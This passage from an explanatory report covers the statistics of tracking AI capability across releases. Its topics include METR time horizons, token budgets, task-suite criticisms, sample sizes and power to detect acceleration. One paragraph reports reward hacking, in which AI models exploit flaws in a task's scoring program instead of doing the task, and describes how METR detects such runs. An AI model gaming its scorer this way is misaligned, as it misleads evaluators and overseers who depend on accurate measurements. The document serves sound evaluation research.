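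A fixed limit therefore causes failures mainly on long tasks that only the newest releases could otherwise solve, which would make the trend too flat. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that newer generations usually do better at large budgets, and warns that scores at a fixed budget may miss more capability as models advance. Raising the limit for each new release makes the trend too steep, because some of the measured growth comes from the larger budget. METR checks whether each release had enough tokens, which guards against the first error. To separate the effect of the budget from that of the release, an evaluator can run old and new releases at several budgets and compare their curves.

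Token budgets can even change which model comes first. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) tested four models on three reasoning benchmarks with limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens, and the rankings reversed on all three. Those limits are tiny compared with what agents use, so the reversals are weak evidence about METR's suite. They do show the risk of combining published benchmark scores without checking the settings.

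The way cheating is scored can also change between releases. Some AI models exploit flaws in a task's scoring program instead of doing the task, which evaluators call reward hacking. METR looks for such runs with AI models, keyword searches and manual checks, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. With 31 long tasks, reclassifying a release's successes on three of them lowers its success rate on those long tasks by about 10 percentage points. In the earlier table of three curves, the curves with 8-hour and 31-hour horizons differed by only 13 points at a task length of eight hours. If newer releases cheat more often, or in ways that are harder to spot, the missed cases will make the trend too steep. Leaked tasks have the same effect, since a newer release has had more chance to train on them.

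### Do a few tasks decide the estimate?

*How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post by shash42, objects that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that contained the horizons of 2025's leading models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long, yet its horizon was 59 minutes. It had failed every task between two and four hours long, of which the post counts only six, mostly cybersecurity puzzles. The topics of these tasks are public, so a developer could raise a model's horizon by training it on similar problems, perhaps without intending to.

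A rough calculation supports the worry about single releases. According to a comment on the post, Opus 4.5 averaged 75% across the suite and GPT-5 averaged 70%, and Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice as long. If all 170 tasks counted equally, that doubling came from succeeding at eight or nine more tasks. At that rate, two more tasks would lengthen a horizon by nearly a fifth.

The post also suggests that the logistic curve may produce the exponential trend almost automatically. shash42 recovered the trend from average scores alone, without knowing which tasks each model had solved. This has to work when the slope is fixed, because the best-fitting horizon is then the one that predicts the observed number of successes. A METR employee replied by fitting a different curve, which also gave exponential growth, though with very wide intervals. In this account, the trend appears because METR's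 tasks are spread fairly evenly across the logarithm of human time and average scores have risen at a steady rate, so the horizon would have stalled if scores had.

Another reply to *How to game the METR plot* points out that the trend rests on six years of releases and on similar trends in other datasets. The 14 tasks are therefore not enough reason to dismiss the long-run slope, but the criticism holds for the newest point on the chart and for any speed-up inferred from it.

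METR considers the task distribution a larger source of uncertainty than any of the analysis choices in its March note. The bootstrap covers only the part of this uncertainty that comes from sampling different tasks of the same kind. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, the estimated doubling time for releases since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, even though most of the tasks stayed the same.

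The original suite consists mainly of programming, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that a computer can score, which also makes it possible for developers to train AI models on them. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other domains, but at very different levels. Horizons on visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. If that ratio stays constant, horizons in both domains double at the same rate. There is less evidence about work that depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's account of METR's November 2026 update, AI models remain weaker at such tasks than at coding. To learn whether the gap is growing, evaluators would need to give the same judgement tasks to a series of releases.

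## How many items, runs and releases are needed?

An evaluator who plans to track an ability across releases has to decide how many items to write, how many times to run each release on them, and how many releases to wait for before judging the speed of progress. Earlier results can help with all three decisions because they show how much scores vary between items, runs and releases.

### Planning for one score

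A GLMM fitted to earlier results estimates these variances in log-odds. For planning, it is easier to convert them to the scale of success rates and use the earlier formula for generalised accuracy:

variance = (item variance + run variance / runs per item) / items

Suppose the item variance is 0.15 and the run variance is 0.10, which would suit a release that scores about 50%:

| Items | Runs per item | Total runs | Standard error |
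|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.9 points |
| 200 | No limit | – | 2.7 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.5 points |

Doubling the number of items reduces the error more than any number of reruns. But new items can be expensive, and the best mix depends on the prices. For a fixed budget, the error is smallest when

runs per item = √((run variance / item variance) × (cost of an item / cost of a run))

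If writing and checking an item costs as much as 100 runs, the best plan has about eight runs per item. Reusing the item across releases lowers this number, because the evaluator pays for the item only once. Over ten releases, the item costs as much as ten runs per release, and the best plan has two or three runs per item in each release.

Runs can be expensive too. Luettgau and colleagues note that solving a single task on some benchmarks costs hundreds of dollars in tokens. A time horizon evaluation at METR takes about 1,000 runs, so at $100 a run it would cost about $100,000. The runs should take about a day, but software failures and checks for cheating usually extend this to at least one or two weeks.

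The variances should come from item-by-item records with several runs per item. Comparing only the total scores from repeated runs wastes most of the information. In an example from Wang with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate of run variance from the totals is about 500 times as variable as the one from individual questions. The item variance also needs a correction, because the variance of item averages over five runs includes a fifth of the run variance. In the example above, the uncorrected estimate would be 0.17 instead of 0.15.

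### The smallest gain a test can detect

For the gap between two releases that attempt the same items, Miller gives the matching formula:

variance of the gap = (ω² + run variance of A / runs of A per item + run variance of B / runs of B per item) / items

Here ω² measures how much B's true lead over A varies from item to item. Pairing removes the difficulty that the releases share, so ω² can be small. Suppose it is 0.05 and each release has a run variance of 0.10. With one run each, the variance of the paired gap on an item is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.25, in line with Wang's rule that a paired gap is about as noisy as one score.

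If the items come in families, ω² splits into a part that varies between families and a part that varies within them:

variance of the gap = family part / families + within-family part / items + run variances, as above, / items

The power of a test is its chance of finding a significant result when a gain of a given size is real. If the true gain were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the 5% significance threshold, half of all estimates would fall short. For 80% power, the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.8 in total. The last column below assumes families of five items, with 0.02 of ω² between families and 0.03 within them:

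| Items | Runs per item | Smallest detectable gain, unrelated items | Smallest detectable gain, families of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 9.9 points | 11.4 points |
| 200 | 5 | 5.9 points | 8.2 points |
| 200 | No limit | 4.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 400 | 1 | 7.0 points | 8.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.4 points | 5.1 points |

Reruns help much more with a paired gap than with a single score, because most of the noise in a paired gap comes from the runs. Wang found this pattern on most of the benchmarks he examined. In one comparison on SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) between two models during training, averaging each model's results over five successive checkpoints raised the gap from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. Families limit the benefit, as the last column shows.

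The invented comparison of releases A and B had slightly less noise than this, and could detect a gain of 8.8 points. If B's true lead is the 6 points observed, a new test of the same size would find a significant difference only about 48% of the time.

Miller calculates that, without run noise, detecting a 3-point gain with 80% power takes about 969 independent questions, and he suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000. With one run per item and the run variances from another of his examples, the requirement rises to almost 3,900. Repeated runs can recover much of the lost precision. On a 198-item test with those variances, going from one run per item to ten lowers the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 points to 7.5.

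Small tests also exaggerate the gains they detect. With 200 unrelated items and one run each, a true improvement of 3 points would be significant only 13% of the time, and only when the estimate was at least 6.9 points. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found a slight tendency for published human evaluations of language systems to report smaller differences when they used more items. Selective publication is one possible explanation.

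Some evaluators accept small tests because each task is hard and a model can't pass it by guessing. Wang agrees that solving one important open problem would be convincing. But until a model succeeds, such a task usually produces only failures, and once several models sometimes succeed, the usual sample size requirements apply.

### Measuring 99% reliability

High reliability takes far more items to measure. METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, from January 2026, has 228 tasks across all lengths.

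A simple calculation also gives 300 tasks. A release that fails 1% of the time would still pass 300 independent tasks in a row about 5% of the time, so with fewer tasks even a perfect record couldn't rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence. If the release failed three of the 300, the Wilson interval for its success rate would run from 97.1% to 99.7%. Before the November 2026 update, METR's tasks ranged in length by a factor of about 10,000, which makes about seven bands if each covers a factor of four. Putting 300 tasks in each band would take around 2,100 tasks.

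The tasks would also have to be nearly free of errors. If 2% were broken, even a perfect release would score only 98%, and METR would estimate every release's 99% horizon as zero. Today's releases reach 99% only on very short tasks, if at all, and METR says such tasks are harder to design and to time reliably. It expects the trend at 99% to resemble those at 50% and 80%. That is plausible, but rare failures could have different causes from common ones, and 228 tasks are too few to test this.

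### Power for a trend

For N releases spaced d months apart, the earlier formula for the error of a trend becomes

standard error of the slope = scatter / (d × √(N(N² − 1)/12))

Going from five releases to ten at the same spacing makes the slope estimate about 2.9 times as precise. Fitting ten releases into the original period makes it only 1.3 times as precise. Evaluators can't make a developer release models more often, but they can test every release and collect data over a longer period.

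Detecting a change of speed takes longer than measuring a steady one. Suppose a developer's scores have risen by 13.6 points a year, like Anthropic's old trend, with a scatter of 1.7 points and a release every two months. The analyst has eight releases up to a breakpoint fixed in advance. These are the smallest speed-ups that later releases would reveal with 80% power:

| Releases after the breakpoint | Time since the breakpoint | Smallest detectable ratio of slopes |
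|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 months | 3.7 |
| 2 | 4 months | 2.4 |
| 3 | 6 months | 2.0 |
| 4 | 8 months | 1.8 |
| 6 | 12 months | 1.6 |

Detecting a doubling of the rate would therefore take about six months. The table assumes the analyst knows the scatter, the trend bends without a jump, and errors in different releases are independent. Relaxing any of these assumptions would usually make detection take longer.

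### How soon could Epoch AI's method detect a doubling?

Ho and colleagues tested their benchmark-linking method on simulated data with a known acceleration. In their example, 600 models are released between 2020 and 2030, and ability starts to rise twice as fast in 2027. Each model is scored on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. The models' abilities vary randomly around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.05 units, or about a month of progress at the 0.55 units a year that the best real models gained.

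The method estimates abilities from the benchmark scores, then fits a line with one breakpoint, mainly to the leading models. It chooses the breakpoint from the data and reports an acceleration if the ratio of the two slopes exceeds a threshold. At moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the rate of improvement within two to three months when all models accelerated. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did.

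These results look much better than the six months in the table above, partly because 60 models a year provide far more data than one developer's record-setting releases. The method also raises many false alarms. When the true rate never changed, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If one period in five contained a real doubling and the method detected every one, only about 40% of its alarms would be correct.

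The short detection time therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, since a detector that always reported an acceleration would have the shortest detection time. Oddly, the detector also caught a fourfold speed-up only slightly sooner than a twofold one, and chance may have produced some of the early detections. Ho and colleagues call their detector ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging cases that deserve a closer look. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but delay detection.

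### Planning by simulation

Formulas become awkward when a plan combines families, repeated runs, missing results and a search for record-setting releases. The evaluator can then use a fitted GLMM to invent data and try out the whole analysis before paying for the real runs:

1. Fit the GLMM to earlier results and note the spread of each random effect: families, items, item-by-release effects and releases around the trend.
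2. Write down a plan, including the number of families, items and runs, the expected release dates, and the smallest change worth detecting.
3. Draw new random effects with those spreads, and add them up to get each release's log-odds on each item.
4. Convert the log-odds to probabilities and draw a success or failure for every planned run.
5. Analyse the invented results exactly as planned for the real ones, including any selection of records or search for a breakpoint.
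6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 about 1,000 times. The share of significant results is the power.
7. Set the change to zero and repeat. The share of significant results is now the false-alarm rate.
8. Adjust the plan until both rates are acceptable.

With 1,000 repetitions, an estimated power of 80% is accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points. Errors in the spreads from step 1 are a larger danger. A spread estimated from eight families could easily be half or twice the true one, so the evaluator should also run the simulation with less favourable values. The simulated data should also include every level of the real data, because a simulation that leaves one out will usually overestimate power. Luettgau and colleagues describe runs within items, items within subdomains and subdomains within domains, with several models attempting the same tasks.

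The change in step 2 should be the smallest one that would matter for a decision. If the evaluator noticed the gain from the last comparison because it was large, that gain is probably an overestimate, and a new test sized to detect it will be too small.

### Choices that help a sequence of releases

An evaluator who replaces a test while tracking successive releases should keep some of the old items to link the old test to the new one. This uses up runs on items that the newest releases nearly always solve, and old items may have leaked into training data. In educational testing, according to Jiang and colleagues, developers routinely check for leaks by watching for shifts in the statistics of reused items. If one linking item suddenly becomes much easier than the others, the evaluator can investigate it and perhaps drop it, so it helps to start with more linking items than necessary.

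Whenever the items, software or token limits change, the evaluator should also rerun some old releases under the new conditions. Each full rerun costs as much as evaluating a new release, but a few releases spread across the ability scale can reveal most large shifts. Retired models can't be rerun. METR ran an early version of GPT-4 and o1-preview on its new tasks before their developer withdrew them, though it was still using its old software. Evaluators can likewise try draft items on any release that is about to be withdrawn. Models with downloadable weights are useful permanent reference points because anyone with suitable hardware can keep running them.

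Hard items need to be ready before the best releases solve nearly everything else. METR expanded its suite at the end of January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new version as nearly saturated. Long tasks are especially laborious to prepare, since timing three people on a 40-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled work if they all succeed. Early runs on the new items are useful even though every release may fail them at first, because the failures show where the older releases stood, which the evaluator can't find out once those releases are retired.

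The analyst should write down the breakpoint and the rule for choosing releases before seeing the scores. A test at a fixed date may miss a change that happens at another time, but the analyst can still search for such a change and label the result exploratory. The analyst should also specify in advance how often to test for a speed-up. In the standard case of five equally spaced tests on accumulating data, using the ordinary 5% threshold each time gives a false alarm about 14% of the time. Raising the threshold from 1.96 to 2.41 standard errors brings the overall rate back to 5% but slows detection. Ho and colleagues suggest that sequential methods of this kind could improve their detector.

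Publishing item-level results lets others check the trend and plan better tests. Wang asks leaderboards to release results for each question, ideally from several runs, so that others can separate item noise from run noise. Jiang and colleagues have started a public repository, OpenEval, for these results. Without item-level results, an index has to use whole-benchmark scores, which makes the weighting arbitrary. In Ho and colleagues' method, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even if every answer stayed the same.

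The main drawback of publishing item-level results is the risk that questions leak. Evaluators can reduce it by keeping the questions private and publishing successes and failures under anonymous item labels, along with each item's family and the time humans take to complete it. They also need to publish records of the human attempts. Nguyen and Fithian could recompute time horizons from results on 228 tasks, but ErnestScribbler had to ask METR for data on which people attempted which tasks.
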